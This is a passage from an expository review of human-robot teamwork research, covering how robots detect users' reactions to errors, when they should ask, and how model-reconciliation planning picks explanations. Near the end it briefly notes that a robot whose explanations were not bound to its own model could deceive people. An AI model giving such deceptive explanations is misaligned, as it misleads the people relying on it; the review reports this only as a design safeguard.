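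People also respond to errors differently in groups than alone. In the coffee study, groups spoke 68.6 sentences per interaction, while people on their own spoke about three. Groups said something informative about nearly 96% of errors, beyond the fact that one had happened, compared with 15% for single users. Much of the groups' talk had nothing to do with the robot, but a microphone near them would have picked up their ongoing discussion of what was going wrong. Speech also became more explicit as the consequences of an uncorrected error became clear. One participant first said "Oh no", then worked out that there would be no coffee without a capsule. The partner outside the damaged building is alone, like the participants who said least.

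### When people notice and don't show it

Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, found that people showed too little, whereas the evidence so far suggests that they show too much. Forty people each had six conversations, 240 in all, with a Furhat robot that talked them through recipes. The script made the robot interrupt, say too much, say too little or make irrelevant comments. After each reply to the robot, participants pressed a button to indicate whether they thought it had made a mistake. They flagged 27.2% of about 2,600 exchanges.

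The researchers then trained models to predict the button presses from video of the participants' faces. They scored the models by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen mistake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct exchange. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. The best model reached 0.48, so none beat guessing. The same kind of model scored 0.78 on 139 short internet clips of faces that were either plainly confused or neutral, which suggests that the method could recognise confusion when people displayed it.

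Human observers did no better on the conversations. Seventeen people watched 20 exchanges without sound. In six of these, the participant had pressed the button to report a mistake by the robot. On average, the observers identified half of the mistakes and 59% of the correct exchanges. They were right 56% of the time overall, whereas answering "no mistake" every time would have scored 70%. They also disagreed with one another about as much as if they had answered at random. Six mistakes are a small sample, and sound would probably have helped. Still, the result suggests that the models failed mainly because participants' faces showed little when they noticed the robot's mistakes.

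### Why the results disagree

Mistakes had different consequences in the two tasks. When a robot arm brings the wrong pipe, the user can see the mistake and can't build the bench. When a robot adds a needless remark about a recipe, the listener can politely let it pass, as people do with one another. In the recipe study, the mistakes did not affect the participants, and the robot followed its script whatever they did, so frowning at it changed nothing. Janssens and colleagues also wonder whether the button itself discouraged other feedback, since someone who can press "mistake" has less reason to look annoyed.

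The studies also differed in who decided that a mismatch had occurred, and this may matter as much as the task.

| Setting | What counted as a mistake | What the detector could use |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly and packing (Stiber and colleagues) | Errors that users remembered and described afterwards | Face, speech, the robot's movements and the user's answer to a question |
| Coffee robot (Stiber and colleagues) | Errors that two coders identified on video | No detector; the coders looked for reactions by eye |
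| Recipe conversations (Janssens and colleagues) | Anything the user flagged with the button at the time | Video of the face only |
| Conversations on five topics (Cao and colleagues) | For the user's side, visible or audible attempts to interrupt and correct | Face, head movements, voice and words |

The errors people remember after the task are probably the conspicuous ones, which they reacted to most. Button presses also record slight and private objections. By contrast, Cao and colleagues' coders could mark a user-side error only if the user did something about it, so their count of 224 leaves out mismatches that people noticed but did not react to. Giving people the same button in an assembly task would show how much of the disagreement comes from the task and how much from the scoring.

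Detection proved hard even when the target was visible interruptions. In Cao and colleagues' 2025 competition, the second round of the annual ERR@HRI, the organisers tested each team's model on people who were not in its training data and supplied a simple baseline model to beat. The baseline detected 39.54% of the system's errors, with 163 false alarms, and 29.03% of the user-side errors, with 97 false alarms. The test set contained 20 sessions, and sessions in the full collection average a little over nine minutes. The user-side scores are consistent with 9 of 31 errors being caught, which would mean that about one alarm in twelve was right. Two teams beat the baseline on each task.

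The same model had an accuracy of 97% when the organisers scored it on three-second stretches of conversation, but a model that never raised an alarm would have done about as well, because only 3.33% of the stretches contained a user-side error. Rare events are also a problem for any detector that runs all the time, because even a low rate of false alarms adds up over thousands of uneventful seconds. Janssens, Verhelst and De Coster, who entered the competition with several models, also named the imbalance between stretches with and without errors as a difficulty, along with the small dataset and coarse labels.

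The 2026 round used webcam recordings that people had made at home, with ordinary lighting and camera angles. Parreira, Spitale and colleagues (2026), in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge*, report that the baseline could barely tell whether someone was watching a film of a failure or one in which everything went well. It scored 0.502 out of 1 on a measure that weights both kinds of film equally. For a second task, 29 people watched clips that stopped just before the outcome and predicted whether things would end well or badly. The models had to infer each prediction from about two seconds of the person's face, and the baseline's AUC was 0.564. Three teams submitted valid models, and each beat the baseline on at least one task. The second task is worth pursuing despite the low baseline score, because a robot that could detect when a person expects a bad outcome could pause before finishing an unwelcome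 action.

Adapting a model to the individual may help more than improving the general model. *Why the face?* (Parreira, Bremers and colleagues, 2025) used neckband cameras pointed up at the chin to film 25 people as they watched films of failures and of ordinary events. On people who were not in the training data, the best neckband model was right 65.8% of the time, against 60.6% for one that used a normal camera. About 58% of the material showed no failure, so always answering "no failure" would have been almost as accurate as the normal-camera model. Training on 5% of a person's own recordings raised accuracy to 84.7% with the neckband and 78.8% with the normal camera. But the researchers chose that 5% at random, so the training data often included other moments from the same reactions used for testing. A fairer test would train on recordings from one day and test on recordings from another.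 In the 2022 follow-up by Stiber and colleagues, adapting the detector to each of five people after a single trial cut its delay by about three quarters of a second.

### Brain signals

When people see something go wrong, their brain activity changes in a characteristic way. Electroencephalography (EEG) can detect this change, known as an error-related potential, through electrodes on the scalp. Because a brain response is harder to suppress than a frown, EEG could in principle reveal the mismatches that people in the recipe study noticed but kept to themselves.

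Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested this on existing recordings, always on a person whose data the model had not used. In one set, 16 people watched a robot select right and wrong targets; in another, 12 people watched a robot act correctly or incorrectly. From EEG alone, the models reached AUCs of about 0.77 and 0.76. These scores are far better than those on recipe conversations, but the comparison favors EEG because the participants were watching for the robot's errors, and errors made up 46% and 35% of the test cases, a much higher share than in ordinary work.

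EEG also doesn't help in every case. Yu and colleagues found that adding it to the information a robot already had improved predictions on average, but in about three out of ten cases the new prediction was no better than the original, or worse. They therefore trained a second model to estimate, case by case, whether EEG was likely to help. When the system used EEG only for the most promising 40% of cases, it kept 69% of the average benefit in the first set of recordings and 87% in the second. On a further set, in which people handed objects to a robot, the second model selected EEG in only 18 of 880 cases, perhaps because hand and eye movements already revealed the person's intention.

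So far researchers have mostly used such signals away from live teamwork. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) took EEG from 12 people who had watched a robot break their expectations, and used it to simulate feedback while training a robot's controller. Someone already wearing a helmet might accept electrodes inside it, but for most teams the equipment is a lot to wear for a signal that is wrong fairly often. Like a frown, the signal also shows only that something seemed wrong, not what it was.

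### Watching or asking

If its partner agrees to cameras, a robot can watch them continuously without taking up any of their attention, but what it learns is unreliable. Asking a question gets a much clearer answer but interrupts the work. The 2025 system uses the partner's face only to decide when to ask. This is a sensible use of weak evidence, because a false alarm then leads to one unnecessary question and a short pause instead of an unnecessary apology or change of plan. Asking also prompts people to report errors they would have kept quiet about. One participant had not meant to report an error, doubting that the robot could fix it, until the robot asked whether everything was all right. Another felt uncomfortable telling the robot it had done something wrong.

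How often a robot should ask depends on its detector and on the job. At the rate of the 2025 competition baseline, a robot that asked after every alarm would ask its partner about twelve questions for each real mismatch it found. People may enjoy the attention in a 50-minute study, but a rescue worker on a long shift probably would not. The robot can raise its threshold, though it will then miss more mismatches, or it can ask only about actions that would be dangerous or hard to undo. In interviews after the assembly and packing tasks, nine people wanted the robot to take less initiative when the stakes were high, when recovery was complicated or when the task naturally involved the user. Several of them suggested that in these cases it should ask for help or explain itself before correcting anything. Sixteen of the 28 wanted both the person and the robot to be able to raise an error, so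 a robot that watches faces should still make it easy for people to say "that's wrong".

In settings like the recipe conversations, where people's faces show almost no sign of a mismatch, it makes more sense for the robot to ask at natural breaks in the task than to wait for a signal. The wording of the question also matters. "Is everything going according to plan?" suits a person watching the robot build a bench. But the partner outside the damaged building might answer "no" to the same question because of the turn, the slow pace or a failing radio. "Did you expect me to turn left here?" ties the answer to one action, and it may draw attention to a turn the partner had not noticed.

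The robot still needs its own fault checks for errors that its partner cannot see, such as the jammed camera.

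## Finding which belief differs, and who is wrong

A robot can learn from a frown or a "no" that its partner is surprised, but not why. When the robot leaves the corridor, its partner may not know about the masonry, may think the robot can climb over it, or may have wanted the robot to ask first. The partner may also be right, for example if the robot's camera has mistaken a shadow for masonry. The robot therefore has to find out which belief differs and who should change it.

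### Where the two models can differ

*EAGER*, Zhang's (2020) summary of a research project at Arizona State University, lists four aspects that a team may need to reconcile. The goal is what each side is trying to achieve. The domain is how each side believes the world works, including what it knows about the starting situation. The cognitive model is how each side reaches a decision from what it knows. Behaviour is the plan itself.

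The domain is broad, so it helps to divide it into three parts: facts about the scene, the robot's abilities, and the rules of the task. Together with goals and reasoning, these are five possible sources of the partner's surprise.

| What differs | Why the turn surprises the partner | Who can usually settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the scene | The robot's map shows masonry in the corridor, and the partner's floor plan doesn't. | Whoever has the better view |
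| The robot's abilities | The partner thinks the robot can climb over the masonry. | The robot's designers, or a trial |
| Rules of the task | The partner thinks the robot must ask before it leaves the route, but its planner has no such rule. | Whoever set the task |
| Goals and priorities | The partner wants the fastest search, but the planner gives more weight to protecting the robot. | Whoever is responsible for the search |
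| Reasoning | Both have the same facts, but the partner hasn't worked out that the side passage leads back to the corridor. | Both, by going through the plan |

The table has no row for behaviour because a mismatch in behaviour comes from a difference in something else. The robot can still correct what its partner expects it to do by listing the rooms it will visit next. This is quick and ends the surprise, but a partner who still thinks the corridor is clear may send a colleague down it.

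### Working back from a question

When people ask about a robot's surprising behavior, they often reveal the belief that made it surprising. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure based on this for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm designed for people with severe motor impairments. The user steers the arm with a joystick, and the robot offers to complete actions such as grasping. Sometimes an offer the user expects doesn't appear.

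Suppose the user then asks, "Why can you not grasp the greenish cup?" The question implies that the robot knows what a greenish cup is, has located this one and can grasp it. The robot can check these assumptions one by one, so it doesn't need a full model of what the user believes.

The robot checks the person's expectations against three stores of information. The object database lists the kinds of object the robot knows. The world model lists the objects it has located and their current state. The action model lists the actions it can perform and their preconditions, which must be true before an action can start. Besch and colleagues distinguish four kinds of divergence, according to whether the divergence concerns general knowledge or the current scene, and whether it concerns objects or actions.

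| | Objects | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | The robot has no entry for pineapples. | The robot has never learned to cut an apple. |
| The current scene | The robot knows green mugs but hasn't located this one. | The robot can pour from a thermos, but its model doesn't show that the gripper is holding one. |

They add a false divergence, in which the user asks why the robot can't do something it can in fact do. The search for the cup then runs as follows.

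1. A language model picks out the action, "grasp", and the object, "greenish cup", and looks for a similar entry in the object database. It finds one for a green mug. If it had found nothing, the robot would have said that it doesn't know this kind of object.
2. The language model looks through the actions that are available now. If grasping the green mug were among them, the robot would reply that it can grasp it after all. It isn't, so the search goes on.
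3. The language model looks for a green mug in the world model and finds only an apple and a thermos. The robot tells the user that it hasn't located the mug, and the search ends.
4. If the mug had been there, the language model would have turned to the blocked actions, which have an unmet precondition. The robot would have named the missing precondition. When an action is neither available nor blocked, the procedure assumes that nobody has trained the robot to do it.

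The search stops at the first mismatch, so a user who faces two obstacles learns of the second only by asking again.

The user can accept the answer or object that the cup is right there. If the user objects, a vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, searches the robot's camera image for the cup. If it finds the cup, it suggests how to move the wheelchair for a clearer view. If it doesn't, or if moving doesn't help, the robot adds the cup to its world model anyway and asks the user to steer the gripper to it, which gives the robot the cup's position. Disagreements about preconditions are simpler to resolve. If the user says "But the microwave is open!", the robot changes the microwave's recorded state from closed to open. Users can't fix gaps in the robot's general knowledge this way, because adding new skills or kinds of object often takes an expert.

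When the user and the robot disagree about the scene, then, the robot accepts the user's account. That is reasonable when the user is sitting a metre from the microwave, but the partner outside the damaged building can't see the corridor. If that partner relied on an old floor plan and said "But the corridor is clear!", the same rule would make the robot delete real rubble from its map. A search robot would do better to ask how the partner knows.

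### How well the search works

Besch and colleagues first questioned the real robot themselves, and it answered every question correctly. They then tested a simulated copy of the robot on 40 episodes, running each one three times. Each episode had an image, a matching world model and a user's question.

| What the robot had to do | Episodes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explain whether an object was in its world model | 13 | 100% |
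| Explain an unmet precondition | 11 | 78.79% |
| Explain an unmet precondition, with a dictionary of odd names | 11 | 92.42% |
| Suggest how to recover when it had not located an object | 16 | 78.12% |

Many of the errors about preconditions came from the names in the robot's database. It listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes interpreted as an Ikea bag. A dictionary of such names fixed most of these errors, though with 11 episodes the improvement amounts to four or five more correct answers out of 33. The scores average ratings by one researcher and by the language model that produced the answers. Their ratings agreed closely, but a model may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes. The 40 episodes included no gaps in general knowledge or false divergences, which came up only in the trial on the real robot.

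The researchers also gave the vision-language model the image and the question without the robot's stores of information. It did considerably worse in all three tasks. A photograph can show that a microwave is open but not that the robot has recorded it as closed, so a model without the robot's records has to guess at the cause.

Besch and colleagues have not yet run a user study, so it is unknown whether the answers help the people they built the robot for. The procedure handles only questions about why an action is impossible, so the robot couldn't use it to explain to the partner outside the building why it chose one possible route over another. The researchers leave such questions for future work.

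### When the robot may be the one that is wrong

Most work on model reconciliation treats the robot's model as correct and looks for what to change in the person's. *Order Matters* (2020) allows that giving an explanation may instead show that the robot's model was wrong, in which case the result is an error report. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does not assume in advance which side is wrong. A person can interrupt the robot in ordinary speech, and a language model then identifies the facts on which the two disagree. The paper proposes a user study built around a dinner party but reports no results, so the procedure of Besch and colleagues is the better-tested version of the idea.

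It is harder to correct whichever of the two is wrong, the person or the robot, when the robot misjudges its own failure. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) found that some causes of failure are visible in camera images while others show up only in force measurements. For the latter, a method that used force data scored 0.99, and no image method scored above 0.55. They then tested six vision-language models, and four of them beat the baseline only after receiving the force data as ten lines of text. Asking a person one question raised the models' accuracy to between 0.70 and 0.81, roughly the reliability of the person who answered.

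These results suggest settling a dispute by asking which side had access to the relevant evidence. The user can see whether the microwave is open, while the robot's force sensor better indicates why its grip failed. A robot that always defers to people, or always defends its own model, would lose one of these sources of evidence. Pathak and Krishna add that a model's own confidence is a poor basis for deciding when to ask for help, and recommend using its measured accuracy and the burden of interrupting someone.

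### When the robot does not know what the person believes

The partner may object without naming the belief at issue. Ho and Tran (2022), in *On Model Reconciliation*, propose a dialogue in which the robot finds the belief by trying out corrections. In their example, block A stands on block B, and the task is to put B on A. The robot plans four steps: lift A off B, put A down, pick up B and stack it on A. The person thinks one step, stacking B on A, is enough.

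From this shorter plan, the robot infers that the person overlooked the rule that the gripper has to hold a block before stacking it, so it states that rule. The person now proposes to pick up B and then stack it. This plan overlooks a second rule, so the robot adds that nothing may stand on a block when the gripper picks it up. The person then accepts the four-step plan.

In general, the person can reply in four ways: accept the plan, point out that part of the correction was unnecessary, say which step would fail and why, or offer a shorter plan. The robot tries small corrections before large ones and uses each reply to choose the next correction.

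The person in the example still misunderstands how unstacking works. Nothing in this task reveals the mistake, so it shows up only in a later task where the blocks are arranged differently. Similarly, a partner in the damaged building may accept the detour but still be wrong about something that matters two rooms later.

Ho and Tran tested the method on 12 standard planning problems, with a program playing the person. The dialogues took between one and seven rounds and produced the same explanations as earlier methods that were given the person's model from the start. One explanation contained 41 corrections in three rounds, more than a real partner could absorb. The method assumes that both sides are truthful, use the same terms and never misunderstand each other, and that the robot's model is correct. People also seldom answer a robot with a complete plan of their own.

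Other methods require less input from the person. Ho and Tran describe earlier work by Grover, Smith and Kambhampati in which the robot shows a plan and the person answers only yes or no. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes explanations that hold for several models the person might have. The search robot could say, "Masonry blocks the corridor and I can't climb over it", which covers both a partner who doesn't know about the masonry and one who overestimates what the robot can do. However, some partners will hear things they already know. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), the robot keeps an estimate of the user's model of it in the same form as its own model. It can then compare the two directly to find what it still needs to explain, though how well this works depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

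A person's actions can also reveal a belief. In an example from *MindHelper* (2026), a man can't find an apple because he is wrong about where it is. The robot infers this false belief by watching him and fetches the apple from the refrigerator. It stays silent about false beliefs that don't hinder him.

### Differences over priorities

A camera can show whether masonry blocks a corridor, but not how much risk to the robot a faster search is worth. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) studied how a team can reach a shared understanding of such priorities. In its online game, three robot scouts crossed an unknown map while balancing four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting resources. The researchers told each of 135 participants how much each goal was worth but didn't tell the scouts. In each round,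 every scout proposed a route and the participant accepted or rejected it.

The scouts used two tendencies to estimate the participant's priorities from these answers. First, people are more likely to accept a route that fits their priorities. Second, people who know the scouts are learning tend to give the answers that teach the scouts most, so the scouts' software also compared each set of answers with the others the participant could have given.

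One third of the participants saw only the proposals. Another third also read a sentence about each route's main benefit. The rest read about each route's drawbacks as well and saw how the scouts' estimate of the priorities was changing. The researchers compared the scouts' ranking of the goals with the true ranking, using a coefficient that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. By the end, the coefficient was about 0.2 with proposals only, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones, though the difference between brief and full explanations was not significant. The scouts' policy was the same in every group, so the explanations must have led people to give more useful answers.

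Participants also estimated the scouts' current priorities. Those who saw only proposals had not improved at this by the end, while those who read full explanations did best. Trust did not differ between the groups, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination.

Yuan and colleagues call this alignment "bidirectional", but only the scouts changed their priorities. The participants learned what the scouts were aiming for and never had reason to reconsider their own aims. That suits a game in which the researchers assign the priorities. In a real search, a human partner who asks for speed may change their mind on hearing that the team would probably lose its only robot by hurrying.

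Later work tested whether matching a person's priorities is worthwhile. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat and Shi (2023) had 54 students search a simulated town for gunmen. At each of 40 sites, a software agent advised them whether to send in an armoured robot first, which was safer but slower. When the agent started with no information about people's priorities, average trust was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the version that adapted to each student, compared with 0.42 and 0.45 for two versions that didn't. Students also followed the adaptive version's advice more often. When the agent started with a good estimate from earlier students, adapting made no difference to trust, and students were less willing to rely on the adaptive version than on the simplest one. Team performance did not differ significantly in either experiment,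 so the results don't show that students benefited from following the adaptive agent's advice more often.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) looked for which priority a physical robot arm had misunderstood. Suppose a person shows the arm several times how to carry a coffee cup across a table. If the cup stays upright every time, the person evidently cares about that. If its distance from a laptop varies widely, the person may not mind, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about the laptop. The robot can't tell which from the movements alone, so it says it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations.

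Twelve people tried this with the real arm. Demonstrations after such an explanation improved what the robot learned by 0.021 on average, on a scale where the best and worst movements differ by 1. Demonstrations without guidance made it worse by 0.018, and those given after people had watched the robot perform the task made it worse by 0.016. The gain is small, and the robot always named the right priority because the researchers had chosen it. The learning method also gave that priority extra weight only when the robot had asked about it. Still, the result agrees with Yuan and colleagues' finding that people find it hard to work out a robot's priorities just by watching it.

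### A false belief can look like a strange priority

Many methods for learning priorities use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the aims that would make a person's choices sensible. This goes wrong if the person is mistaken about the world. Suppose the partner most wants to keep the robot safe and sends it down the main corridor, not knowing that the ceiling there is about to fall. If the robot knows about the ceiling and assumes that the partner does too, it will conclude that the partner doesn't mind risk. Zhang warns that in such cases the robot may learn the opposite of what the person wants.

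One remedy is to infer the person's beliefs first. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) tested this on demonstrations by users who misunderstood how their controls worked. The standard method failed to recover what the users wanted, but it succeeded once the researchers had estimated the users' mistaken beliefs and accounted for them. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a 2020 method by Gong and Zhang that infers beliefs and priorities together. In practice, beliefs and priorities are hard to separate because many combinations of them fit the same choice. A robot that can talk could more easily ask its partner whether they think the corridor is safe.

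Even a perfect record of what the person asked for may not be enough. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) proves that a single set of rewards may not produce the behaviour the person wants in both the person's picture of the world and the robot's model of it. The robot should then try to meet the person's expectations under its own model, and recognise when it can't. For the search robot, that means reaching the rooms beyond the corridor safely, and telling the partner if no safe route exists.

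### When both sides have the same facts and aims

A person and a robot can share priorities and still judge a decision differently. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated the town search with a person and an adviser who were both extremely cautious. Trust was still generally low. The adviser chose what would turn out best on average, while the simulated person judged each piece of advice by what happened next. When no gunman appeared, sending in the armoured robot looked like a waste of time. The simulation assumes that people judge advice this way and doesn't test whether they do.

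People can also be wrong about how a robot reasons. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, had 150 people teach a virtual robot the concepts it needed for a puzzle. The robot learned only from sets of three tokens that people showed it, never from what they said. Someone who laid out three small tokens in order to teach "large" had in fact taught it "small". Participants typed what they meant to teach in up to ten words, and a language model matched this to a list of concepts. The researchers then calculated a score:

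mismatch = 1 − (concepts learned that the person meant to teach ÷ all concepts learned)

If the robot learned nothing, the score was 1. The formula leaves out anything the person meant to teach but didn't, so someone who tries to teach colours and shapes but succeeds only with colours should score 0. The researchers' worked example gives 0.5 instead.

People who saw feedback based on the score taught an average of 10.52 out of 13 concepts, compared with 9.54 for those who heard only whether the robot had learned something and 8.88 for those without feedback. The difference between the first two groups is significant only in a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction. People in the first group also didn't think they understood the robot better. They rated their grasp of how it learned at 2.06 out of 5, compared with 2.24 and 2.28 in the other groups. The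 feedback seems to have improved people's teaching without correcting their beliefs about the robot.

Sometimes neither side is plainly wrong. Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) call such cases "reasonable disagreements" in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* and propose that the remedy depends on how the person sees the machine. Someone who sees it as a tool will treat the dispute as technical, and going through the evidence should help. Someone who sees it as a teammate may take the same dispute as a lack of support or a breach of its role, and may first want the robot to acknowledge their point of view. The theory is preliminary, and Matthews and colleagues say that evidence on humanlike conflicts with machines is limited. Research on older forms of automation suggests that operators commonly settle a conflict by ignoring the machine and relying on their own judgement, which is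 risky when only the robot has seen the masonry.

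## Working out what the explanation must say

Once a robot knows where its model of the task differs from its partner's, it has to decide which differences to mention. Mentioning them all takes time and makes the important ones easy to miss. Mentioning just one may leave the partner still confused, or confused about something else. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to calculate which differences to mention. Earlier planning software had explained a plan only in terms of its own model, which helps an expert debugging the software but not a person who understands the task differently.

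### The best plan in two models

In a planning model, each action has preconditions, effects and a cost. If a plan reaches the goal in a model, its cost in that model is the total cost of its actions. If it doesn't, for example because it leads through a blocked passage, its cost is infinite. A plan is optimal in a model if no other plan has a lower cost in that model.

The method assumes that the robot's plan is optimal in the robot's model. The plan needs explaining if it isn't optimal in the person's model of the robot. An explanation is a set of updates to the person's model. Each update adds a statement that the robot's model contains or removes one that it doesn't. The explanation is complete if it meets this condition:

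cost of the robot's plan in the updated model = cost of the cheapest plan in the updated model

Suppose three routes lead to a room the search robot has to reach. Route A takes 14 minutes because of rubble, B takes 6 and C takes 9, so the robot chooses B. The partner, who has an old floor plan, believes A takes 4 minutes, B is blocked and C takes 9. The partner also wrongly thinks a storeroom door is locked, but no route passes through the storeroom.

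| What the robot tells the partner | A | B | C | Route that looks best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | blocked | 9 | A |
| "B is open" | 4 | 6 | 9 | A |
| "A has rubble" | 14 | blocked | 9 | C |
| "The storeroom door is open" | 4 | blocked | 9 | A |
| "B is open, and A has rubble" | 14 | 6 | 9 | B |

A partner who hears only that B is open will wonder why the robot did not take A, which looks two minutes shorter. One who hears only about the rubble will give up on A but expect the robot to take C. Together, the two facts make B the best route in both models, so the robot does not need to mention the door.

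Chakraborti and colleagues also count an incomplete set of updates as an explanation if it brings the robot's plan closer to the best one. By that standard, "B is open" is an explanation, because it reduces the gap between B and the best route from infinity to two minutes. "A has rubble" isn't, because B still looks impassable. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, made completeness part of the definition. They also allow for a narrower question, in which the person names an alternative plan, called a foil, and the robot's plan has to beat only that one. If the partner asks why the robot didn't take C, "B is open" is enough, because B takes 6 minutes and C takes 9, but if the partner asks about A, the robot still has to give both facts.

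### Four kinds of explanation

A model patch explanation gives the person every difference between the robot's model and their own. It is always complete, because the person ends up with the robot's model, but it can be very long. A plan patch explanation gives only the differences that concern actions in the robot's plan. It shows that the plan would work, but not always that it is the best one. A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of updates that makes the robot's plan optimal in the person's model. A minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest set that does this and remains complete whatever other differences the person learns about later.

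For the three routes, the minimally complete and minimally monotonic explanations are the same, because learning about the door later changes nothing. They differ in the researchers' own example of the Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm and a torso that moves up and down. The Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. To move a block, the robot therefore plans to pick it up, tuck its arm, drive and put the block down. A person who knows none of this thinks the tucking is a wasted step.

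| Kind of explanation | Three routes | Fetch |
|---|---|---|
| Model patch | B is open. A has rubble. The storeroom door is open. | Driving requires a tucked arm. Driving requires a lowered torso. Tucking the arm lowers the torso. |
| Plan patch | B is open. | The same three facts |
| Minimally complete | B is open. A has rubble. | Driving requires a tucked arm. |
| Minimally monotonic | B is open. A has rubble. | Driving requires a lowered torso. Tucking the arm lowers the torso. |

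Telling the person that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to justify the plan at first. But if they later read in the manual that the torso must be down too, the plan looks wrong again, because it seems to lack a step that lowers the torso. The two facts in the monotonic explanation prevent this, but they leave the person thinking that the robot could just as well lower its torso without tucking its arm, since either takes one step. Although the definition accepts such a tie, someone who asks why the robot tucks its arm will need the third fact.

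The smallest explanation isn't always unique. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that people value some explanations more than others that are equivalent in theory. According to Sreedharan and colleagues, people in the study behind this finding preferred explanations about the effects of actions. A robot that only counts updates cannot choose between two explanations of the same length.

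A minimal explanation can leave some false beliefs uncorrected, as in Ho and Tran's block-stacking dialogue. The partner who understands why the robot took B still thinks the storeroom is locked, and may tell a colleague not to search it. The calculation does rule out deliberate falsehoods, because every update has to agree with the robot's model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a robot without this restriction could deceive people.

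### Searching for the smallest explanation

To find a minimally complete explanation, the robot searches through possible versions of the person's model.

1. It starts with the person's model as it is.
2. It picks an unchecked version with as few updates as possible and works out the cheapest plan in it.
3. If the robot's own plan costs no more than that, the search ends, and the updates in this version are the explanation.
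4. If not, the robot creates further versions, each with one more update, and returns to step 2. Among versions with the same number of updates, it starts with those that concern an action in its own plan or in the plan that currently looks cheapest.

The robot checks small sets before large ones, so the first set that works is as small as possible. In the damaged building, the last step points the robot to B, which it plans to take, and A, which the partner expects it to take. The door has nothing to do with either, so the robot tries it last.

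The search for a minimally monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction, starting from the robot's own model. The robot looks for the largest set of facts it can safely leave out, then tells the person the rest. If leaving out the rubble makes the plan look wrong, the robot can skip every larger set of omissions that includes the rubble. On four problems with ten differences each, this shortcut reduced the number of models to examine from 1,024 to between 32 and 128.

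Chakraborti and colleagues tested the searches on standard planning problems after randomly deleting parts of the person's model. With ten differences, minimally complete explanations contained one to three updates and monotonic ones contained one to five. But in one set of transport problems with five differences, both kinds needed four or five updates, so there was little to leave out. Plan patches were also often long. In planetary rover problems, they included nine or ten of the ten differences and still did not guarantee that the plan would look best.

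Search time rose steeply with the number of differences. On four block-stacking problems, a minimally complete explanation took between 2 and 19 seconds to find with three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten. The slow part is working out the best plan in each version of the model.

The researchers therefore tried a quicker test. It checks that the robot's plan works, that every step in it serves a purpose, and that either the plan's cost has fallen or the person's expected plan no longer works. In most cases this saved little time. On two of the transport problems it cut the search from nearly 100 seconds to 36, but it returned three updates where a complete explanation needed five. In the example of the three routes, "B is open" passes the test because B now works and its cost has dropped from infinity to 6, yet the partner still thinks A is better.

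### Do people explain this way, and does it help them?

A year later, the group published a study under the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018). They used maps on a screen to run two experiments about a robot searching a disaster site.

In the first study, 22 students played the robot. For each of 12 plans, they saw the true map and a teammate's outdated one. They had to annotate the teammate's map so that the plan would look workable and the best available. Twelve students had no limit on what they could say, and they mostly marked every difference. The other ten had to use as little information as possible, and their explanations were mostly minimally complete. The researchers had expected people to leave out irrelevant details even without the instruction. They suggest that doing so didn't seem worthwhile because the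 maps had so few differences and nobody was short of time.

People who were told to be brief said less. But few explanations in either group were plan patches, so even these people included facts that ruled out the alternatives. In the damaged building, they would have mentioned the rubble on A as well as the opening at B.

Participants in the experiment were shown beforehand how to annotate a map, as Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge, so the results don't show that people would choose to explain a plan by listing differences. Most participants thought map updates were necessary but were less sure that they were sufficient, and many added written comments. Some compared the plan's cost with the cost of a particular alternative. Others left out facts that the teammate would discover by watching the plan succeed. For example, a partner who has just seen the robot come out at the far end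 of B already knows that B is open and needs to hear only about the rubble.

In the second experiment, 27 people played the human commander on the same 12 maps. The robot proposed a route, and the participant judged whether it was the best one or only workable. Participants earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. They could also pass without losing points. The researchers warned them that they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible route, although the robot never proposed one. If a participant asked for an explanation of the robot's best route, the game updated the participant's map with a model patch, a plan patch or a minimally complete explanation, chosen at random.

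Most people who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly. With model patches and minimally complete explanations, this is weak evidence, because the right answer was always "best" and anyone who always gave that answer would have scored perfectly. Plan patches were a better test, because on four or five of the maps (the paper gives both numbers) they did not prove that the route was the best. Participants generally recognised this, which suggests that people can tell a complete explanation from an incomplete one, at least on a map.

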